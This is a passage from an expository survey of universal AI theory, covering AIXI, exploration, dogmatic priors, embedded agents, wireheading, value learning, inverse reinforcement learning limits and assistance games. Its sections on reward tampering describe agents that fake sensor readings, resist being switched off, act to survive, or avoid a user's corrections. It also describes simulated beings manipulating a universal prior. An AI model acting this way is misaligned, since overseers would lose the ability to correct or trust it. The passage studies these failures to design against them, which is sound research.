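Demski and Garrabrant list further failures that become possible without realisability, including badly calibrated probabilities, bad estimates of hidden quantities and wrong conclusions about cause and effect. They also note that a Bayesian agent still never does much worse at prediction than its best hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is false. With Solomonoff's prior, the agent therefore predicts nearly as well as any computer program could, even in a world that no program describes. But this guarantee covers only predictions, and they write that nobody knows whether the agent would also act well in such a world.

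### AIXI, the ideal agent over all computable worlds

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. The result is AIXI, an agent that considers every environment a program can describe. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. If $\nu$ is an environment and $K(\nu)$ the length of its shortest description, AIXI's overall belief about the percepts $e_1 \dots e_t$ that would follow the actions $a_1 \dots a_t$ is

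$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_1 \dots e_t \,\|\, a_1 \dots a_t).$$

AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under $\xi$, which takes unlimited computation to find. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes this theory of universal AI as the well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

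Hutter defined AIXI to be Bayes-optimal, meaning that it would earn the most reward on average if environments occurred with the frequencies in its prior. A more informative standard is asymptotic optimality, which requires that in every environment in the class, the value of the agent's policy approaches the best value still attainable. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not meet this standard.

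AIXI fails because it may stop experimenting. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, but in general not the results of actions it never takes. The robot with the two wrong hypotheses would have the same trouble if it could see the kitchen floor only by going there. After enough clean days it would judge the trip a waste of battery, stay on its dock and get no evidence that it was wrong.

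This can happen even when the truth is among the hypotheses. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example that amounts to a choice between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B either never gives a reward or gives a reward of 1 at every step from some unknown starting step onward. The agent assigns a 50 per cent probability to B never giving a reward and spreads the other 50 per cent over the possible starting steps, with 25 per cent on the first step. Its discount rate is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1.

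At the start, trying B once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the 0.5 from never trying it. But suppose the agent tries B at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never pay is now 102/103. Trying B once more would lose about 0.05 in reward if it failed, and the expected gain would be only about 0.005 even if B, assuming it ever pays, had already started. The agent therefore never tries B again. If B starts to pay at step 200, the agent will get half of the available reward from then on.

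The agent is right to stop given its beliefs, and if those beliefs are correct, it loses out in only about one such situation in 103. Asymptotic optimality rules out even this loss, so an agent with correct beliefs can fail to meet the standard without having chosen badly. The example does show that an agent can have unlimited time and the truth among its hypotheses, and still never find the truth.

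### Priors that experience does not correct

A bad prior does far more damage. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. They start with an ordinary universal prior and mix in a heavily weighted environment that behaves exactly as that prior predicts while the agent obeys the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it disobeys. When this environment has a probability of about 99 per cent, disobeying has an expected value of less than 0.01. The agent obeys as long as the policy's expected value is higher than that.

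Experience does not weaken the belief, because the punishing environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions while the agent follows the prescribed policy. In one example, the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the prescribed policy makes AIXI get only every third bit right, when tossing a coin would get about half right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also includes a "Gödel prior" that prevents a version of AIXI with limited computing time from taking any actions.

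An agent with a dogmatic prior satisfies realisability because it gives every computable environment some probability. Its beliefs are still incorrect unless 99 per cent of the environments it might be in really do punish disobedience. In pure prediction, realisability leads to correct beliefs in the long run because the data arrive whatever the agent believes. But when an agent's beliefs determine which data it gets, it can satisfy realisability and still have incorrect beliefs for ever.

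One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages that produce these priors are unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural programming language, and they report that the most notable attempt to find one failed. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, because it depends on a choice of language that the theory leaves open. They also mention that the Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally in environments where it can always get from any state to any other, provided it discounts the future less and less as time passes. It can then always risk another experiment, because its mistakes are reversible and it has more and more future in which to use what it learns.

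### Exploring for ever

Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s, makes an agent keep experimenting. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its posterior. It acts on that hypothesis for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then picks again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.

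Thompson sampling works because the posterior of the true environment does not fall to zero, so the agent keeps picking that environment and learning what the best policy does. The agent also picks false hypotheses that predict more reward, tests them and refutes them. In the lever example, it will now and then pick a hypothesis under which lever B has started to give reward, and pull B. If B does give reward from step 200, the agent will find out. However, this exploration gives up reward that, by its own beliefs, the agent should have kept. If the prior is correct, AIXI gets at least as much reward on average, so the advantage of Thompson sampling is that it protects against a bad prior.

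*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent with an even stronger guarantee. The agent, Inq, is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. As long as its horizon is bounded, its value approaches the best attainable value with probability 1, not just on average.

"The best attainable value" means the best value the agent can still reach from its current situation. A robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs, unable to move, is acting optimally because nothing it could do would be better. A stricter measure is regret, which here means the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the environment from the start. To show that regret per step becomes negligible, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

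Without that assumption, enough exploration can destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that there are no longer recognisable opportunities to bring it about. The agent's own destruction is one such event. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because anything with normal powers to act in the real world has the means to destroy itself.

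The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has tried something 100 times, with bad results, and is about to give it up for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after the 101st try. An agent that never makes that try would fall short of the optimum in that environment by a fixed amount for ever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after the 101st try and every later one. If each repetition of some act has at least a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 repetitions is at most about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000.

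This argument assumes that the true environment offers no way of getting close to the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could safely stop exploring. The assumption is mild, and Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and Inq, try everything whether or not it holds. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he may have missed something wonderful. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to eventually decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

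An agent in a dangerous world can't count on experience to correct all its beliefs. If it needs to know whether a particular fall would destroy it and has no safe way to find out, unlimited time doesn't help. It has to rely on its prior or on someone else's knowledge.

Cohen and colleagues choose the latter. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It sometimes lets a mentor, who might be a person, choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) uses a similar scheme in an agent designed not to seize control of its own reward signal. Both results assume that the agent gives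 some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of choosing. They guarantee only the mentor's level of performance, which is well short of "the right action", though the agent may do much better.

### Agents inside the world they model

All of these agents are separate from their environments, but a real agent has to store its model inside the world it is modelling. The agent is smaller than that world, so its model can't record every detail of the world, which includes the agent and the model itself.

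Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent could know the true laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, since these might have a short description, but be unable to work out most of their consequences. The agent needs those consequences to apply Bayes' rule, because it can't tell how far to raise or lower a hypothesis's probability without knowing how probable the hypothesis makes its evidence. Unlimited computation removes this obstacle, but an agent that has it is no longer an ordinary part of a computable world.

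Programs can generate or approximate all of AIXI's hypotheses, but no program can compute AIXI's own behaviour. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not, in general, among those hypotheses, so realisability fails. Making both agents computable does not solve the problem. If each predicts the other by running the other's program, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Game theorists call the missing condition a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns nonzero probability to how the others actually behave.

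An agent that reasons about itself can also go wrong in a way that longer thinking makes worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, and takes the five if it proves that doing so leads to more money. If it finds no proof, it takes the ten. Suppose it found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". It would then take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make it true, and by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, this means the statement is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the five, though it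 would have got the ten if it had stopped sooner.

### What recent work on universal agents repairs

The best-developed solution to the grain-of-truth problem is the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle, such as what another program will eventually do. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use it can include one another among their hypotheses.

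In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses describe whole universes, including its own behaviour, and it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They prove that these agents have a grain of truth, so their predictions of one another converge. Each agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy because it expects the copy to do the same.

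This fills the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but it doesn't ensure that the agents learn to act optimally. They settle into a state in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs. They can still hold mistaken beliefs about actions that nobody tries, as AIXI can.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) does prove a guarantee about actions. Its agent, AIQI, does not model its environment. It predicts the total reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but it acts at random in a small fixed share of steps. If its hypotheses contain a grain of truth, its value eventually comes as close to the optimum as its designer chooses. But the random actions never stop, so AIQI will eventually carry out any short sequence of actions that remains available to it, including one that destroys it. Like the others, this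 guarantee compares the agent's value with the best value attainable from the situation the agent has reached.

A third line of work tries to avoid assuming realisability. Some programs in the universal prior eventually stop producing output, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Other researchers have interpreted this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, which other theorists recommend for agents whose hypotheses may all be false. They show how to calculate values from such beliefs and extend AIXI to objectives other than reward. They do not show that the resulting agent learns to act well in a world outside its hypotheses.

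All of these agents still need unlimited computation, or something stronger, in the case of the oracle.

### Could someone manipulate a universal prior?

Demski and Garrabrant warn that a search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find agents with goals of their own. The universal prior covers every program, and some short programs simulate entire universes. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that agents elsewhere base their decisions on the universal prior. The beings could then make their universe output the same data that such an agent observes. They would match the data until the agent faced a decision they cared about, and then switch to whatever prediction suited them.

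Their program might even have more weight than the true one. A program that describes the real world also has to specify which of the world's many data streams belongs to the agent, and that takes many bits. The simulated beings can save some of those bits by concentrating on the streams most worth influencing.

Solomonoff's bound limits how often this can work. If the true program is 100 bits long and the data are zeros and ones, the agent makes at most 100 wrong guesses, whoever causes them. But the bound does not restrict when the errors happen, so the beings could wait to cause errors until the agent faces decisions it cannot reverse.

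Nobody has shown that such programs would have a large share of the prior. The beings would have to want this influence, agree on how to use it, and guess what an agent they cannot simulate would do with their predictions. The problem would also affect only agents with enough computation to simulate universes, because other agents could not use these hypotheses to make predictions.

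## Why unlimited computation does not supply the objective

An agent with correct beliefs about the world can predict what each action would lead to, but it still needs an objective to rank the outcomes. More computation only makes it better at pursuing the objective it has, even if that objective is wrong. The agent can try to learn the right objective from people, but their behaviour fits many accounts of what they want, including some that are exact opposites. To choose between these accounts, the agent needs assumptions about people that neither computation nor observation can supply.

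### Why AIXI would seize its reward signal

AIXI maximises its reward, which its designers intend as a measure of how well it does its task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess agent that receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a more intelligent one will realise that it can modify its sensors to always report 1.

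Researchers call this wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares it to a 1950s experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and soon forgot to eat and sleep.

AIXI would have all the facts right. It might predict perfectly that its designers would be horrified, but that prediction would affect its choice only if they were likely to reduce its reward, for example by switching it off. It would then have a reason to stop them.

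Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, calculate when such an agent would start to tamper. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Setting the box to report a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $q$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $q\bar r + (1-q)$, because no world can give a reward above 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

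$$q > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

This threshold is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5 and about 91 per cent if $\bar r$ is 0.9. The agent may well start sooner, since the calculation assumes that a world without a box would give the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to find out about the delusion box. AIXI might stop exploring before then, but its designers could hardly rely on that. According to *Delusion box*, a wiki entry on the idea, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

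An agent whose sensor always reports maximum reward could still cause harm. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because once its reward is at the maximum, only a change to the agent itself can reduce it.

Changing the objective does not necessarily stop an agent from tampering with its observations. Ring and Orseau consider agents that can use a box to rewrite what they observe. An agent whose goal is to see particular observations uses the box to fake success, and one that earns utility by predicting its observations correctly uses it to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids the box, because it learns little from observations it has written itself. Wyeth and Hutter's extension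 of AIXI lets a designer assign a utility to any history of actions and observations, but this doesn't remove the problem by itself, because the designer would have to know which of the agent's possible actions amount to tampering.

### From maximising a signal to learning what it stands for

A utility agent, which Bill Hibbard proposed as a remedy, values states of the world instead of signals about them. A chess agent of this type values winning positions on the board. It has no reason to fake its sensor readings, because doing so would leave the board unchanged.

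This removes the motive for tampering, but the designer now has to write down the whole objective. That is easy for chess and very hard for most things people care about. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites Yudkowsky's example of a universe that repeats a single happy experience until the end of time. Such a universe contains plenty of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it has no variety or growth.

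In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn the objective instead. A value learner has a probability distribution over possible objectives and evaluates each action by

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\,u(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible history of what the agent does and observes, and $u$ is a possible objective. This is the uncertain-objective version of the ideal agent. The formula uses the beliefs about the objective that the agent will have after the history $h$, not its present ones. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a drone delivering a sandwich to explain why the drone has to evaluate its actions by the objective it will have afterwards. If an agent instead evaluated plans by its present best guess, it would have a reason to avoid learning, because its later self might then work towards something else.

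According to the post, value learners do not wirehead in the traditional sense, because the rule that connects histories to objectives, $P(u \mid h)$, is part of the agent's definition and is not stored anywhere the agent can overwrite it. This is true, but the agent can still produce misleading evidence as input to the rule.

Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess example in which the agent can either keep a game level or lose it. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true objective, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to a false one, under which losing is worth 1. A level game is worth 0 under both. Losing therefore has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent should keep the game level.

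However, the agent treats every reward as an accurate evaluation of the position. If it loses the game and sets its sensor to report 1, only the false objective will fit the evidence. The posterior for that objective then becomes 1, which gives the plan a value of 1, so the agent deliberately loses the game.

The same thing happens in general. After the agent receives reward $r$ in some state, only objectives that give the state a value of $r$ remain, so the state's average value across them is also $r$. The value learner therefore maximises the reward signal, exactly as AIXI does.

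In Bayesian terms, the agent is misspecified, because it is wrong about how the evidence relates to the truth. A sensor that always reports 1 provides no evidence about the objective, so the probability of the false objective should have stayed at 1/3. This error lets the agent predict which way its beliefs will move. An agent with correct beliefs cannot do this, because its present probabilities equal the average of its possible future ones.

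Everitt and Hutter turn this symptom into a safeguard. Their agent predicts its reward in two ways, once from its model of the world, including its sensors, and once from its beliefs about the objective. It may take an action only if the two predictions match in every state the action could lead to. For the plan to lose and tamper, the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but the beliefs about the objective give that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. With this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

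$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\,P(u)\,u(s),$$

where $s$ is the resulting state. This formula contains no reward signal for the agent to manipulate. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state with a fake maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent with only honest states to choose from.

The rule adapts a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which examines when agents that learn values have a reason to steer their own learning. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer still has to provide the prior over objectives.

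### Five ways to collect diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several agent designs in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward program mistakenly favours rocks, and the user corrects it only if the agent visits them. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. All the agents plan perfectly, and they behave differently only because they maximise different objectives.

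| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it will actually receive | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| The score its present reward program gives to future states, allowing for later changes to the program | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| The same score, ignoring the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
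| The user's real objective, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

The agent that ends up collecting only rocks avoids the user because a corrected program would make it collect fewer rocks later, not because it aims to tamper with its reward. An agent can therefore protect a wrong objective for the same reason it would protect a right one.

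The agent that learns the user's real objective is the closest to an ideal agent that is uncertain about its objective. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's corrections is to make them more informative. They add that even this could go badly, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the user. The post *Reward function learning* makes the more general point that a learning process has different properties when the agent can influence it.

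This agent also depends heavily on its prior over objectives and on the likelihood, which specifies how probable each correction would be under each objective. It cannot work out either for itself. A robot can learn how reliable its dirt sensor is by comparing the readings with the floor, but it never observes the user's real objective, so it has nothing to compare the corrections with. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the designer has to specify the likelihood. The agent that considers what the user would have set under a safe policy avoids this requirement, because it can learn to predict the user's settings. But it then takes those settings as its objective, even if the user would have made a mistake.

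### Opposite objectives that fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out someone's reward function from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong consider how far this could go with unlimited evidence. They assume that the machine already knows the person's entire policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

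They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The machine's task is to infer $R$ from $\pi$ without being given $p$.

For every planner $p$ there is an opposite planner $-p$, which does what $p$ would do if the reward function had its sign reversed. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged:

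$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum mops up spills and wipes muddy shoes at the door. The owner may want clean floors and be fairly good at getting them, or may want dirty floors and be so irrational as to do the opposite of what would make them dirty. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation changes their relative probabilities.

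If the robot considers only these two explanations and gives the first a probability of $q$, the expected value of an action is

$$q\,R(a) - (1-q)\,R(a) = (2q-1)\,R(a).$$

At $q = 0.6$, the robot chooses the right action, and at $q = 0.5$, it is indifferent between all its actions. At $q = 0.4$, it does its best to make the floors dirty. The value of $q$ stays where it started, however long the robot observes the owner and however much it computes.

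A cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either. If a policy has value $V$ under $R$, it falls short of the best possible policy by $V_{\max} - V$ under $R$ and by $V - V_{\min}$ under $-R$. These shortfalls add up to $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, the largest shortfall any policy can have under either reward function, so at least one of them is at least half that large.

The explanation with the signs reversed seems contrived, but a preference for simple hypotheses, such as the one in Solomonoff's prior, does not rule it out. Describing $(-p, -R)$ takes only a few more bits than describing $(p, R)$, because the description only adds two minus signs.

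Simplicity even favours some wrong explanations over the true one. The person might want nothing and just follow $\pi$, or might want to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes at each moment, for its own sake. Any explanation that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct $\pi$, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. These two explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as possible. The true explanation probably has to be longer, because it also separates what the person wants from the person's mistakes. If it were 100 bits longer, Solomonoff's prior would give it about $10^{30}$ times less weight.

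Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate the extra information with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, though irrelevant, changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour includes every offer, but a true explanation must also specify how much of each offer was due to bias. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements, and one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions.

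The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, but the problem of reversed signs does not depend on it. Both problems assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation had the shortest description, but only by building the answer into the language.

Some wrong explanations do more harm than others. If people want nothing, every action has a value of zero, so this explanation doesn't affect which action the machine chooses. The explanation that people want to do exactly what they do is worse, because it would lead a machine to help a chess player keep making the same blunders.

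### What assumptions about people can settle

The obvious reply is that people are not perfectly anti-rational. If we assume they are more likely to choose what they want than its opposite, $q$ is above 0.5, which is enough for the robot in the example to choose correctly. Mindermann and Armstrong are open to this reply. They write that their result is "no reason for despair", and they hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, will settle the rest.

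Mindermann and Armstrong also observe that people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. People cannot get these judgements from observation alone either, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. The two call these assumptions normative because they are partly about what counts as rational.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, someone who values their health has a reason to value sleep. An explanation of their behaviour that fits this pattern is more plausible than one that treats each habit as a separate desire.

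These replies rule out many possibilities, but a plausible assumption can still give the wrong answer. One common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Suppose someone wants to give up smoking but accepts nine out of ten cigarettes they are offered. The noisily rational model implies that the person prefers smoking, by a margin of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units. With more data of this kind, a machine that uses the model only becomes more certain that the person prefers smoking.

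*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much a machine could infer about rewards from infinite data. Even if the machine has the right model of how people plan, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Someone who goes to a café every morning may want the coffee or the company. Observing people in more than one environment can reduce this ambiguity, for instance by showing whether the person still goes when the café is empty. It does not help with reversed signs, because a planner $p$ with reward $R$ behaves the same in every environment as the reversed planner $-p$ with reward $-R$.

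In practice, the model of how people plan is always partly wrong. In most models, for example, people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that they discount the near future more steeply. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

It therefore matters how sensitive the inferred reward is to errors in the model. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate a given error. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a wrong model could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that improving the model reduced them. But Freedman, Shah and Dragan found that a mistake about which options a person had could be catastrophic in some cases. Approximate assumptions are sometimes good enough,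 though there is no general guarantee.

A machine that knows $\pi$ could also avoid the problem by imitating the person, which requires no reward function. But it would copy the person's mistakes and have no basis for doing better.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Instead of inferring an objective from behaviour, a machine could discuss it with people. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this might take. The model has $N$ agents, some of them people and some of them machines, and $M$ objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and may have different priors, and they exchange messages about the scores they expect. They have reached agreement when, for every objective $j$ and every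 pair of agents $i$ and $k$,

$$P\bigl(\,|E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]| \le \varepsilon_j\,\bigr) > 1 - \delta_j.$$

Any two agents' expected scores differ by no more than a small tolerance $\varepsilon_j$, except with a small probability, at most $\delta_j$. We write $\varepsilon$ for the smallest tolerance.

Nayebi proves that in some cases, agreement requires a number of bits proportional to at least

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

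Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computation, whatever method of communication they use. Nayebi therefore recommends that designers seek consensus on a small set of values.

The size of the bound depends mainly on how many agents have to agree. For two agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, or roughly 3 kilobytes, ignoring the unknown constant. For a million agents, it gives more than 800 terabytes. The $N^2$ factor arises because every pair of agents has to agree, including every pair of people. This is a much stronger requirement than having a machine understand each person.

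A second bound is more daunting. It applies when each bit can change the likelihoods by at most a constant factor and the agents first establish a common prior by a particular method. They may then need a number of bits proportional to at least

$$M N^2 \bigl(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states and $\nu$ measures how far apart the priors are. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a state, $D$ is about $10^{30}$. Even a small difference between the priors then makes agreement by this route hopeless in the worst case.

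Agents with unlimited computation eventually agree. Nayebi's method needs at most on the order of $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ messages, where $\delta$ is the overall probability of failure. For agents with limited computation, who can only evaluate individual states and sample from one another's beliefs, the guaranteed time is exponential in $D$. In one example, two such agents share a prior, have a single objective, and accept a tolerance and a failure probability of one half. If their conversation must also resemble one between perfect Bayesians, the guaranteed limit is about $10^{10^{13}}$ steps, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe.

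This figure is an upper limit for one method, so real agents might need far less time. However, Nayebi proves that some cases are exponentially slow for every method of the same sampling type. In these cases, the agents' beliefs differ only about something extremely rare, and they may have to draw an enormous number of samples to find it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of covering all situations equally.

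These results support the view that computation cannot replace information from people, but they only concern whether the agents agree. All the agents could agree on a mistaken estimate, and a machine with correct beliefs could choose the right action without convincing anyone. The model also takes the objectives $f_j$ as given and assumes every agent can evaluate them, so it does not address the problem of reversed signs, where the machine has to find out what the objectives are.

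### Are the problems that remain the hard ones?

Nayebi studies ideal agents to learn about real ones, because anything hard for an ideal agent will be at least as hard in practice. Yudkowsky has defended a similar method with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow from another as the steps of a calculation do. Shannon's perfect player needs an impossible amount of computation, but it shows what kind of work choosing a move involves. Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computation do not yet understand it, and certainly cannot solve it with less.

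In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) uses the same method to decide which problems to work on. Someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles does not worry about petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car might plan the whole route around charging points. Wentworth treats computation and data like petrol stations because they keep getting cheaper. An agent with enough of both could make the best possible predictions. The hard problems are those that would remain, such as how to turn what people want into something for the agent to predict. Wentworth notes that data scientists already find this harder than the prediction itself.

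In a comment on the post, John Maxwell objects that some failures appear only in the limit. One example is that simulated beings might manipulate a universal prior, since no existing algorithm has this problem and nobody expects to run Solomonoff's method. Maxwell suggests asking whether a failure would affect any algorithm scaled up far enough, or only one idealised algorithm.

Wentworth accepts that one algorithm's failure does not show that a problem is hard. Removing the limits on computation and data leaves every solution to the original problem available, so it cannot make the problem harder. If designers can avoid manipulation of the prior by not using Solomonoff's method, that problem is easy with or without the limits. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited resources.

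This is a good answer to Maxwell, but it supports only half of the method. It shows that a problem nobody can solve with unlimited computation will also be unsolved without it, but not that the other problems are easy. Chess remained hard for decades after Shannon described the perfect player. Similarly, a machine with a poor model of its users may do serious harm even if unlimited computation would have improved the model. Donald Hobson, another commenter, makes a more modest case for the method. Hobson argues that assuming infinite computation helps identify which parts of a problem people can solve without solving the rest, and that an infinite algorithm is often a good starting point for finding a practical one.

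Everitt and Hutter give a different reason to study ideal agents. An intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like a perfect Bayesian, so agents may come to resemble the ideal as they become more capable. If so, failures such as seizing control of the reward signal would also become more likely.

Much of the dispute over whether an ideal agent would choose the right action comes from two uses of "correct beliefs". People who think it would choose correctly usually include correct beliefs about the objective. The proof then applies, and unlimited computation leaves nothing for the designer to get wrong. People who think the objective would still be a problem usually mean only correct beliefs about the world, and they are also right, as AIXI shows.

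They can still disagree about how much the designer would have to add to an agent's correct beliefs about the world to give it correct beliefs about the objective. A perfect predictor could work out what a robot vacuum's owner would say if the robot asked for instructions now, after the owner had slept on the question, or after the owner had spent an hour hearing the robot's best arguments for leaving the floor dirty. If the three answers differ, the predictions alone do not determine which one the robot should follow.

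## Agents that treat their objective as uncertain

A designer who cannot write down an objective can still build a machine that pursues a person's objective and learns what it is from the person's behavior. Such a machine is a version of the ideal agent that is uncertain about its objective. It has a reason to let the person switch it off, because people usually switch a machine off when something is going wrong. That reason depends on how accurate the machine's beliefs about the person are, and it weakens as the machine has less left to learn about the objective.

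### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a robot, which most researchers now call an assistance game:

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which fixes what the person wants. Both players know the probabilities, but only the person sees $\theta$.
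2. At each step, both players see the current state $s$. The person takes an action $a_H$ and the robot takes an action $a_R$.
3. The step earns a reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, which counts equally for both players.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the players act again.

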